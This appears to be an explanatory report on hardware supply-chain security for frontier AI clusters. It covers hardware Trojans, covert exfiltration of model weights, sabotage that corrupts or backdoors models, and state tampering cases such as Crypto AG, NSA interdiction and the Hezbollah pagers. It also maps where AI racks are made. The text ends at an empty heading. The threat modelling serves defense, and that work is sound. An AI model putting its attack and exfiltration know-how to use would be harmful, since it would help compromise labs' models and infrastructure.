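# Trusted hardware for AI clusters: provenance, inspection and the lessons of the Trusted Foundry program

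## What hardware integrity means for an AI cluster

A component has hardware integrity if it does what its approved design specifies and nothing else. A company that trains frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) has less reason than most computer buyers to take this for granted, because its models are worth stealing or sabotaging and its machines pass through many firms and several countries before they reach the data center. A hostile state with influence over any one of those firms could alter a chip, a circuit board or the software stored in a device, and the buyer might never notice. The US Defense Department faced the same problem with military chips, and in 2004 it set up the Trusted Foundry program to buy them from a production line it had vetted. AI labs need far more chips, and they buy them from factories that serve customers worldwide.

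### The parts of a cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of servers that work together on one computation. Its accelerators are chips that do the huge matrix multiplications needed to train a model and to run it afterwards (inference). Most accelerators are GPUs, which descend from the chips in graphics cards. A current example is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack, or cabinet of servers, wired up as a single machine. It holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to NVIDIA. The CPUs are the host processors, general-purpose chips that start jobs, prepare data and send work to the GPUs. Each GPU also has 288 gigabytes of stacked memory, made of layered memory chips mounted beside the processor in the same package.

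The GPUs exchange results constantly. According to the technical guide *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), this traffic runs through switch chips inside the rack and through network cards between racks. Another processor, the DPU, handles data movement and infrastructure tasks, according to TechInformed's *Nvidia turns Rubin into a full AI factory pitch*. Cables and larger switches connect the racks. Servers normally also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer that administers the server even when the server is off.

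NVIDIA counts 1,296 chips in one rack and about 40,000 GPUs in a site that draws 100 megawatts. That works out to about 556 racks and 720,000 chips, counting only NVIDIA's own chips and the stacked memory, not the ordinary memory, power electronics and controllers that other companies supply.

Many of these parts run firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. The hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang learned how much firmware a computer needs by building a laptop from openly published designs. His *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* (bunnie studios) reports that every modern computer must run several pieces of closed firmware before it reaches the owner's first instruction.

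### Where a state could interfere

An accelerator begins as a description in code. Its designers combine their own circuits with ready-made blocks licensed from other firms, and design software turns the result into a layout file that describes the chip's geometry. The factory, or fab, uses the layout to make masks, which are roughly stencils for light, and prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with them. A packaging plant cuts up the wafers and mounts the chips with their memory. Contract manufacturers then build the boards, servers and racks, and freight companies deliver them. The vendor sends out firmware updates for years afterwards. A well-designed device installs an update only if it carries a valid signature, which the vendor produces with a secret signing key.

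| Point of interference | Whom the attacker must compromise | What one success affects |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A designer, or a firm that licenses circuit blocks to the designer | Every unit of that chip, or every product that contains the block |
| Design tools | The software supplier, or the designer's own copy of the tool | Every design that passes through the altered tool |
| Fab | Staff with access to layout data, masks or the production process | Every chip from the altered masks |
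| Packaging | The packaging plant or a memory supplier | The batches that the plant handles |
| Board and server assembly | The contract manufacturer or one of its parts suppliers | Anything from a few boards to a whole product line |
| Shipping | A carrier, a warehouse or a customs office | The consignments that the attacker opens |
| Firmware updates | The vendor's build or distribution system | Every device that installs the update |
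| Signing keys | The people or machines that hold the key | Potentially every device that trusts the key, if the attacker can also deliver the firmware |

*Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023), a survey, states that, as a general rule, the earlier an attacker gets in, the wider the impact and the lower the cost. Researchers have tested early-stage attacks. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) cites work that inserted malicious circuits at several steps of the design software, and one group that built a malicious processor by modifying Leon, an open-source design. Researchers in experiments like these control the design they attack, so the results show that the method works but not whether any state has managed it inside a commercial accelerator.

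An attacker at the fab has a harder job than one in the design office because, according to *T-TER* (2019), the fab attacker sees only the physical layout, without the code that explains what each part is for. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) says the attacker can add, swap or remove circuitry. Adding it requires finding empty space on the silicon and running a wire from there to a connection that matters for security. That is difficult, but perhaps less so than it sounds. Huang, who has edited masks professionally, calls chips "surprisingly malleable" even after the design is final. The buyer receives what *T-TER* calls "a literal black box from the foundry" and can't readily see whether it was altered.

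An attacker can tamper with hardware more cheaply during assembly. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) repeats Huang's rough prices for hiding a malicious chip on a board, which are tens of thousands of dollars for a simple version and several hundred thousand for one in a package barely larger than the silicon. Companies post their own representatives in factories, mostly because of counterfeit and recycled parts, but according to the same slides this does not stop an advanced attacker. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists cables, cooling and power systems as other things an attacker could alter before installation.

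Tampering with hardware during shipping lets the attacker choose the victim, although it looks like the weakest option in the table because each opened box yields only a few machines. Couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers all handle the finished product, and Huang points out that an attacker can buy a device, alter it and return it to the seller for resale. A change to the masks reaches every customer, including those with good laboratories, which gives many more people a chance to find it.

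### Trigger, payload and a way out

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. Its trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is the harm it then does. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes two common kinds of trigger. A combinational trigger fires when certain internal signals occur at the same moment. For example, the Trojan might flip the value on one wire when two others both carry a 1. A sequential trigger fires after a long series of events, which the Trojan may count.

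Testing rarely sets off a well-designed Trojan trigger, so during ordinary tests the chip behaves exactly as a clean one would. If a Trojan activates only on one particular 64-bit pattern, a tester trying a billion patterns every second would need about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) of them.

Some Trojans have no trigger and are always on. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) notes that these must leave the chip's normal function unchanged to stay hidden. They can instead work through side effects, such as changes in temperature or current that someone nearby could measure.

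*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says a payload in an accelerator could corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or extract information. This is a one-line summary of earlier research, not evidence of real cases. The survey gives more detail on the Hermes attack of 2021, in which an attacker with physical access reads the unencrypted traffic on the link between a GPU and its host and recovers an entire neural network. A malicious chip on the board could sit on the same link.

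Theft needs a third part, a route for getting the copied model out of the data center. IAPS distinguishes three: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels. The obstacle is the size of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts at terabytes for frontier models. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, which would take about 250 years to send through a covert channel at a thousand bits per second, or about three months at a million bits per second.

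Smaller secrets are much easier to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would pass through the slower of those two channels in a quarter of a second, although the attacker would still need to obtain the encrypted weights some other way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that the techniques behind a model can also leak in a short written description. A Trojan that could never leak the model itself might therefore still reveal how it was built.

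### Theft and sabotage need different defenses

Sabotage, unlike theft, doesn't require the attacker to get data out of the cluster. The attacker wants the computation to go wrong, and the lab itself releases the damage in its product. RAND's 2024 study deals only with theft. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that industry and government both give too little attention to protecting models against tampering. They distinguish sabotage in the narrow sense, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

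Their analysis also gives a reason not to overrate hardware. They regard poisoned training data as the main route to a corrupted model and give other routes lower priority, and they expect benchmarks to catch a plain loss of ability fairly easily. A state that can get what it wants by posting text on the public internet may see little point in corrupting a fab. Slight damage is harder to detect. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry group that works on protection against states, the SL5 Task Force, described covert sabotage that gradually wastes a developer's resources. Thiergart expects the incentive for it to grow steeply once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, because a developer who loses weeks at that stage may never catch up.

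A lab can guard against theft with controls outside the suspect machine. If everything that leaves the cluster has to pass through a gate with limited bandwidth, a compromised GPU behind the gate cannot send out terabytes, whatever its circuits contain. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes such a design, with strictly separated zones and links that can physically carry data in only one direction. The gate then has to be trustworthy, but gates are far simpler than GPUs, and a lab needs far fewer of them.

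A gate cannot stop a wrong answer that looks like a right one, so to guard against sabotage a lab has to check the computation itself, for example by repeating part of it on other machines and comparing the results. This works only if the two sets of machines do not share the same Trojan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the same problem for a related scheme, in which rival states re-run samples of each other's AI work in a data center that both trust. The states would need confidence that no firm in the chip supply chain had introduced a weakness, and the paper says it is unclear what could provide that confidence.

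### A genuine chip can still be malicious

Provenance, authenticity and integrity are easy to confuse. Provenance is the documented origin and handling history of a component. Authenticity means that the component is what its label describes and comes from the maker named there. Integrity means that the component does what its approved design specifies and nothing else.

Suppose a lab buys an accelerator with complete paperwork. Every company that held it has signed for it, the seals are intact, and a secret key in the chip proves that it came from the named vendor. Two years earlier, however, an intelligence service had recruited an engineer at the fab, who added a small malicious circuit to the masks. No check on the chip's history will reveal the circuit, because the papers are accurate and the chip is authentic. Conversely, a chip bought from an unknown reseller with no papers may be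 sound.

Software can be checked with a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short string that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. Experts can review a program once and publish its hash, and anyone else can then confirm that they hold the same program. Huang's central point is that hardware has no equivalent. To compare a modern chip with its design, an examiner has to either strip it layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys it, so that it can never go into a server, or use an X-ray imaging method that requires a machine the size of a building. Even a chip that matches its layout perfectly can contain a Trojan, if an attacker got in through the design tools and inserted it into the layout file.

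The checks that a computer runs on itself depend on its hardware, so a malicious chip could report the correct hash for altered software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, accepts that whoever can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that gets around every other security mechanism. Confidential computing (processing data in a hardware-protected area that the host cannot read) and a tamper-proof module for storing weights therefore both depend on hardware that was not tampered with during manufacture. Experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked them fourth and eighth in importance among possible work on AI security.

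### The five security levels

How much of this a lab should worry about depends on the attacker. RAND defines five security levels for increasingly capable attackers. SL1 should stop amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000. SL2 should stop a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000, and SL3 insiders and criminal groups of about ten experts with $1 million. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. SL5 addresses the most capable states' few top-priority operations, with 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of anything public. RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of these operations.

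Hardware tampering is mainly a threat from attackers at the upper end of this scale. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated it substantially harder for the two weakest classes, who lack the factory contacts and the ability to sustain a long effort. An SL5 attacker can easily afford an implant that costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

A frontier lab could use shipping records, test results, microscope images and signed statements from the chips themselves as evidence that its hardware is sound against an SL5 attacker. The worth of each depends on who did the checking, which attacker they had in mind and what they left unexamined. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority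 state operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves open the more hopeful possibility that several layers of standard security might be enough even around insecure AI chips. In that case, a lab would need strong evidence about a few boundary devices but could accept weaker evidence about its accelerators, at least where theft is the worry.

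## What states have done to equipment before it reached the buyer

Good evidence supports three cases of a state tampering with equipment before delivery. The CIA and West German intelligence owned a Swiss maker of cipher machines, the US National Security Agency (NSA) opened network equipment in transit, and Israel sold explosive pagers to Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon. Each counts as documented because the state's own papers, or an admission by its leader, support it. A case is officially alleged if a government or a senior official, serving or retired, has asserted it without publishing proof. A case is disputed if journalists have reported it without physical evidence and the companies or governments concerned reject the account.

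### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold machines that encrypted diplomatic and military messages. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and the West German foreign intelligence service, the BND, each owned half of the company from June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from 1994. Miller (2020), in *How the CIA used Crypto AG encryption devices to spy on countries*, reported that more than 120 countries were customers, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican.

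The owners changed the encryption algorithms rather than making the machines transmit their keys or adding a secret switch. The altered machines produced messages that looked properly scrambled, but NSA codebreakers could sometimes read them in seconds instead of months. According to Miller, the company built sound versions for friendly governments and weakened ones for everybody else.

Some customers became suspicious. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina concluded that someone had broken the encryption on its Crypto equipment. The company's leading cryptologist flew to Buenos Aires, blamed an outdated voice scrambler, and assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable. They kept buying. Syria also complained, and an engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed its machines without permission. The NSA noticed that it could no longer read Syrian traffic, and Crypto's chief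 executive fired Frutiger in 1977. Gizmodo notes that most of the staff apparently did not know who owned the firm, so a customer could have questioned nearly all of them, received honest answers, and still not found out.

The rigging of Crypto AG's machines came to light slowly. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, and after his release he voiced his suspicions in public. A 1998 magazine article, quoted in Intel Today's *CRYPTO AG — “MINERVA A History”* (2020), described American eavesdropping on 120 countries through the company's machines, but the case would still have been graded as disputed in 2000. In February 2020 journalists reported on two documents they had obtained, a CIA history from 2004 and a German oral history from 2008. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, wrote that specialists had long known of the rigging and that only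 the documents were new. According to The Black Vault, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny holding records on the company, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later that year found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known of the rigging since 1993.

### NSA interdiction

Interdiction means intercepting equipment in transit to alter it before delivery. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes it best. Servers and routers bound for a target are diverted to a secret location, where staff carefully open the packages, install a "beacon" (an implant that later contacts NSA computers), repack the devices and send them on. The article doesn't specify whether the implant is an added part or altered firmware.

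It describes the result of one operation, in which the NSA had implanted a beacon in equipment that the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment planned to use in the country's internet backbone. The beacon sent no signal for several months, then contacted the NSA. Analysts unexpectedly found that Syria's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone, and the NSA began to collect records of who called whom and from where. It used this access to reach other mobile networks in the region, and obtained the content of calls through one telephone switch.

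The NSA controlled neither the manufacturer nor, as far as the article shows, the carrier. Cisco's boxes appear in the photographs, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) describes the company's countermeasure. Maass's *Core Secrets* discusses other leaked papers, which suggest that clandestine agents in the field may do some of the interception work.

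No customer is known to have found one of these implants. The practice became public because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took the agency's files. *Der Spiegel* reported it in December 2013 and the photographs followed in May 2014, according to *Cisco slams NSA for intercepting packages en route to customers* (2014). The NSA had written up its Syrian success for its own staff more than three years before these reports.

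### The pagers sold to Hezbollah

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, hid explosives in walkie-talkies before it did the same with pagers. A retired agent told CBS that Hezbollah started buying the walkie-talkies ten years before they exploded (Superville, 2024, *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work*). In 2022 Mossad learned that Hezbollah was buying pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese firm, and decided to become the supplier.

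The pagers reached Hezbollah through front companies. Gold Apollo's founder said that a Hungarian company, BAC Consulting, designed and made the pager and paid a royalty for the brand. Reporters who went to the company's address in Budapest found little except a sheet of paper with its name on it, according to Fortune (2024). The pager's battery was not sold on the open market, so someone set up web shops listing it and wrote forum posts praising it. A salesperson then cut the price until Hezbollah's buyer agreed.

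Dawn's *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that the altered pager held six grams of plastic explosive in a thin sheet between two battery cells, next to a strip of flammable material that served as the detonator. Unlike ordinary detonators, which are metal cylinders, the strip contained no metal, so X-rays did not reveal it.

When the pagers arrived in February 2024, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners, which raised no alarm. It also noticed at some point that the batteries drained too fast, but kept handing out the pagers. The fast drain was a clue to the tampering, because the explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of the battery pack, which left it with much less energy than a 35-gram pack should hold. Weighing the pack and running a discharge test would have shown that something in it was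 not battery, though not what it was.

Hezbollah's pagers exploded on September 17, 2024, and its walkie-talkies exploded a day later. The explosions killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to Reuters. L'Orient Today reported that Mossad detonated the pagers once it suspected that Hezbollah might be discovering the tampering, so inspection may have come close to exposing it. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told his cabinet in November that he had approved the attack (DW, *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack*, 2024).

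In the pager and cipher machine cases, the attacker designed the equipment, so checking it against the design or confirming the supplier would have found nothing wrong. Only the Syrian routers had been altered after they left an honest manufacturer.

### The Supermicro dispute

The best-known allegation about servers is much weaker. In *The Big Hack* (*Bloomberg Businessweek*, October 2018), Robertson and Riley reported that Chinese military operatives had added chips to server boards designed by Supermicro, a Californian company. Agents had supposedly bribed or threatened managers at the Chinese factories that assembled the boards. The chips, some no larger than a grain of rice, reportedly connected to the baseboard management controller and let an attacker alter what the server ran. The article cited 17 unnamed people and counted almost 30 affected companies, including Apple and Amazon.

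Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it in unusually specific terms. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any server, and repeated the denial in a letter to Congress. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies, and Britain's cybersecurity agency took the same view of Apple's and Amazon's denials. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said he had seen no evidence. Rob Joyce of the NSA asked anyone who could hand over an altered board to come forward.

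Nobody has publicly produced the chip that Bloomberg reported on Supermicro boards, and the article's pictures of it were illustrations. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware researcher and one of the few experts named in the article, later said he was uneasy because the attack resembled hypothetical examples he had given the reporter. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test its boards, including the type in the article and boards sold to companies named there, and the firm found nothing. The test is limited evidence because the accused company paid for it and boards outside the sample could still have been altered.

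Robertson and Riley published a follow-up, *The Long Hack*, in February 2021. It described a longer series of events, including altered startup firmware on Pentagon servers in 2010, a breach at Intel in 2014 through a Supermicro update site, and FBI warnings about added chips. More people spoke on the record this time, but those who discussed the chips mostly described briefings they had received. Supermicro rejected the story as a jumble of inaccurate allegations. Bloomberg has not retracted either article.

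The claim remains disputed, and the 2018 version looks unlikely as written. A technician can find an added chip by comparing the circuit board with its drawings or with an older unit. If altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, many people could have found one and would have had a reason to show it. Denials are not enough to rule the claim out, though, since Crypto AG's managers also denied everything for decades. The method itself is plausible, because by Huang's estimates a state could easily afford a hidden board implant.

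### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Yossi Cohen, who led Mossad from 2016 to 2021, made the most sweeping recent claim. He said in an October 2025 interview that Israel had placed manipulated equipment in "every country you can imagine" (Linn, 2025, *Ex-Mossad chief says pager operations extend to 'every country you can imagine'*). According to JNS, he also said that he had developed the method between 2002 and 2004 and that Israel had used it against Hezbollah in 2006. Cohen named no devices and had an obvious interest in making Israel's enemies distrust their equipment, so his claim is officially alleged at most.

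In January 2025, Mohammad Javad Zarif, then an Iranian vice-president, said that Iran had found explosives inside a centrifuge platform it had bought for its nuclear program. If true, this is a rare instance of a buyer catching tampering before the attacker used it. Iran published no proof, so the claim remains an official allegation. The Jerusalem Post separately reports that Israel carried out many operations with altered equipment in Iran after 2002.

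In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks, including tracking and remote shutdown, in the H20, an AI accelerator built for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence. US lawmakers were then debating whether to require location checks on exported chips, so the accusation has a political explanation as well as a technical one.

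Reuters reported in May 2025 that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Reuters did not name its sources or any manufacturer, and the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the report. Extra radios can have innocent explanations, such as a circuit board shared by several products.

US authorities have reportedly hidden location trackers in some server shipments to catch smugglers, but none of these reports documents a malicious implant in an AI server. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) covers research into what compromised hardware could do to a model, not an actual attack. In November 2026 Nvidia's board opened an investigation into allegations that a Chinese intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The allegations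 do not involve altered chips. According to CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang*, the board saw no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security.

| Case | Grade | What the attacker is said to have controlled | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, 1970 to about 2018 | Documented | The vendor and its designs | Leaked agency histories |
| NSA interdiction, by 2010 | Documented | Equipment in transit | Leaked agency files |
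| Hezbollah's pagers, 2024 | Documented | A false vendor and its designs | The attacker set them off |
| Explosives in Iranian equipment, 2025 claim | Officially alleged | A supplier or a shipment | Inspection, according to Iran |
| Nvidia H20, 2025 claim | Officially alleged | The vendor's design | A regulator's accusation |
| Supermicro boards, 2018 and 2021 reports | Disputed | Assembly plants and firmware | Mostly anonymous sources |
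| Solar inverters, 2025 report | Disputed | The manufacturers | Anonymous sources |

### Why no fab attack has come to light

No case in the table involves a fab. Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious change made inside a fab to any commercial chip, although researchers have built working hardware Trojans themselves. Either states rarely attempt this, because they have easier ways to get what they want, or they do it and nobody notices.

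How strongly the absence of publicly known fab attacks suggests that none happened depends on how likely a fab Trojan is to be detected and made public. As an invented example, suppose states had carried out ten attacks, each with a 50% chance of exposure. The chance that all ten stayed hidden would be about one in a thousand, so the absence of known cases would be strong evidence that the ten attacks never happened. If each had a 2% chance of exposure, all ten would stay hidden about 82% of the time. Someone who initially thought ten attacks and none equally likely would then lower the probability of ten only to about 45%.

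Buyers appear to be poor at detecting tampering. In none of the three documented cases did the buyer's own inspection expose the operation, even though Hezbollah had thousands of samples and strong reason to be careful. A Trojan in a modern chip is far harder to find than six grams of explosive. Leaks are more likely to expose an operation, but the leak about Crypto AG took half a century. The published part of Snowden's files confirms no change made in a fab, which is slight evidence that the NSA did not do this often before 2013 but little evidence about China or Russia.

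A buyer who finds tampering may keep quiet, because announcing it alerts the attacker and embarrasses the buyer. RAND included a small number of advanced state methods in its list of attacks only because several experts testified that states had used them; there was no public evidence. Those methods may not include fab attacks, but the public record omits some things that specialists believe have happened.

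Intent is also hard to prove, so even a circuit that everyone agrees is present may never be confirmed as an attack. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012), Skorobogatov and Woods reported an undocumented access key in a programmable chip with military uses. The manufacturer denied having designed a backdoor, and critics thought the key belonged to a leftover factory test function.

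The argument that states rarely put Trojans in chip masks is that they have easier methods. The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG for less than $6 million, by Miller's account, and could then choose what weaknesses to build into its products. The NSA article lists interdiction among the unit's "most productive operations". A state that can buy the vendor or tamper with a shipment has little reason to alter a mask, which is harder and means waiting months for the chips. It also can't recall a faulty Trojan, but if it owns the vendor it can send out a correction.

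The closest case to chip-level tampering may also have gone through the vendor. Perlroth, Larson and Shane, in *N.S.A. Able to Foil Basic Safeguards of Privacy on Web* (2013), reported from leaked files that the NSA had found ways into some commercial encryption chips, either by getting chipmakers to insert backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws. The published account identified neither the chips nor which method was used. If chipmakers did help, the agency would not have needed to deceive a fab.

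Fab attacks are probably rare, but the reason to think so is their cost, not the fact that nobody has found one. This is less reassuring for a frontier lab than for an ordinary buyer, because it assumes that the attacker has a cheaper route, such as a corrupt employee, an unguarded shipment or a weak firmware update. A lab that closes those routes gives a determined state more reason to consider the fab, and the lab can't judge how likely that is from the past behavior of states that had easier options.

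## Where an AI server rack is made, from wafer to finished rack

NVIDIA designs the main chips of the Vera Rubin NVL72 and the layout of the rack, but other companies do the manufacturing. NVIDIA counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries that contribute to Vera Rubin systems, and 150 partner companies in Taiwan alone. A state could try to recruit someone at any of them, although a recruit at the sliding-rail maker could do far less harm than one at the chip fab. Large buyers now receive these racks, and NVIDIA expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in a single quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

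### The processor package

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of the Vera Rubin chips in early 2026 on its 3-nanometer process, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Squashes Vera Rubin Rumors* (2026). NVIDIA has no other manufacturer for them. Engineers draw a chip's layout for one foundry's process, so moving production to Samsung or Intel would mean redoing much of the physical design and testing it all again.

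TSMC is expanding in Arizona, where its actual and planned investment exceeds $265 billion, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026). Most server chips still come from Asia, though. In October 2025, TSMC made its first Arizona wafers of Blackwell, NVIDIA's previous chip generation, but they needed packaging in Taiwan.

The stacked memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, or from Micron, an American company that makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Each stack sits on a base layer of logic circuits, and all data moving between the GPU and the stack passes through that layer. A Trojan there would be in the path of the model's weights. SK Hynix has TSMC make its base layer, so a buyer who chooses SK Hynix may still be relying on the same foundry.

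TSMC then mounts the GPU silicon and the memory side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring, mostly at plants in Taiwan. Packaging specialists such as ASE (Taiwan) and Amkor (United States) can do some of the steps. The assembly sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that spreads the chip's tiny contacts out to a spacing an ordinary board can handle. Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan are leading substrate makers, and Ajinomoto, also in Japan, supplies nearly all of the insulating film inside the substrates. If Ajinomoto's plants closed, production of AI chips would soon stop, but the film poses almost no security risk because it has no circuits in which to hide anything.

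### From circuit boards to a tested rack

The finished packages go onto circuit boards, and the boards go into trays. A Vera Rubin rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays. NVIDIA describes the trays as cable-free, which means circuit boards have to carry the connections that cables otherwise would. A copper spine links the trays inside the rack, and optical fibers connect racks over longer distances. An optical transceiver, a small module at each end of a fiber, turns electrical signals into light and back.

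Power shelves convert the building's supply into the direct current that the trays use, and pumps push liquid through metal plates on top of the chips to cool them. Mexico is the largest source of AI-related cooling products, with 34.6% of the trade in 2024–2025, according to México, ¿Cómo Vamos? (2026). NVIDIA gives all racks of this generation the same power, cooling and mechanical design, which more than 80 partners support. Many parts are therefore interchangeable, so a buyer who distrusts one company's power shelf can ask for another's, but cannot replace the GPU in the same way.

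The contract manufacturer builds the trays, loads their firmware and runs test programs on them. It then fills the rack, connects the cooling and runs the whole machine under heavy load before packing it. These tests are designed to find faults such as a bad solder joint, a leaking hose or a GPU that miscalculates when hot, and they miss a Trojan that activates only on a rare trigger.

### Who assembles the servers

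Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese, produce most AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware. Foxconn has about 60% of NVIDIA's next-generation server business, according to estimates in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s ‘Cutting-Edge’ Vera Rubin AI Servers Are Already in Development by Foxconn*. Dell, HPE, Supermicro and others sell Vera Rubin systems under their own names, but the company named on a rack often did not build it.

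All three Taiwanese companies have plants in Taiwan, as well as older plants in mainland China that make laptops, phones and other electronics. Their new server capacity is largely in North America. Foxconn announced in April 2026 that it was building one of the world's largest AI server factories near Guadalajara, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Inventec, a smaller Taiwanese manufacturer, plans to invest $450 million in Ciudad Juárez, on the Texas border, where Pegatron reportedly already has five plants.

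Wiwynn, a Wistron subsidiary that builds servers for cloud companies, expanded in Juárez in 2024 and 2025 and then announced a $150 million manufacturing and testing plant across the border in El Paso County, according to the Dallas Fed. Elsewhere in the United States, Foxconn is in Houston, Wistron in Fort Worth, and Quanta in California and Tennessee. The manufacturers disclose more about how much they invest than about how many racks they can build. ASUS, for example, gave no number when it said in November that it would ship more Vera Rubin racks, as EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026) noted.

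Opportimes (2026) gives US Commerce Department figures for imports of computers in 2025, a category that includes servers but also laptops and peripherals:

| Country | US computer imports, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | $89.9 billion | 36% |
| Taiwan | $85.5 billion | 34% |
| Vietnam | $33.8 billion | 13% |
| Thailand | $20.8 billion | 8% |
| All others, including China | $21.0 billion | 8% |

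Taiwan supplied 36% of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%, according to figures from the Mexican bank Banamex reported in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026). Mexico moved ahead in the second quarter, with nearly 40%. China's share of US purchases of computer equipment fell from 60.4% in 2017 to 2% in the first half of 2026.

The dollar amounts are less reliable than the shares. Banamex counted $60.4 billion of Mexican servers sold to US data centers in the first half of 2026. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026) counted $82.9 billion of Mexican server exports in the same months and said that the United States takes about 94% of them, which is still over $17 billion more than Banamex's figure. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* gives $46.9 billion for the first five months of the year, while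 *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* gives the same sum for seven months. The figures conflict partly because analysts define the category differently. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that definitions of AI-related trade vary widely, and that the broad ones include many goods unrelated to AI.

For a security analyst, S&P's most useful figure is that Mexico imported $28.4 billion worth of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, equal to about a third of the value of its server exports. Some of those machines may have stayed in Mexico, but the figure suggests that many "Mexican" servers arrive from Taiwan already built, or as trays complete enough for customs officers to class as servers, and that factories in Mexico then put them into racks and test them.

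### Tariffs and investment pledges

In April 2025 NVIDIA pledged to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years, with Foxconn and Wistron doing the assembly in Texas. US tariffs have done less to encourage domestic production than the political debate about them suggests. Most AI servers from Mexico enter the United States under favorable tariff treatment that requires no minimum share of North American content. A manufacturer can therefore import nearly every part from Asia, assemble the rack in Juárez and still avoid the duty. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA also strongly encouraged their Taiwanese suppliers to build in Mexico.

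In January 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips but exempted those meant for American data centers. In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, Hsiao (2026) calculated that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country in the first half of the year with little or no tariff paid on them. According to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026), the Commerce Department owed a report by July 1 that would help decide whether the exemption survives, but had not published it by late August.

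A newer proposal could discourage assembly in Texas. On November 25, 2026, the US Trade Representative published a draft tariff on Taiwanese goods that exempts complete servers, network switches and chips. *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) explains that power supplies, fans and heat exchangers imported separately are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A company could import a finished rack without paying the new duty, but pay 15% or perhaps 25% on the power supplies it imports to build the same rack in Houston. The draft may change, since hearings do not begin until late January 2027.

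### What still comes from China

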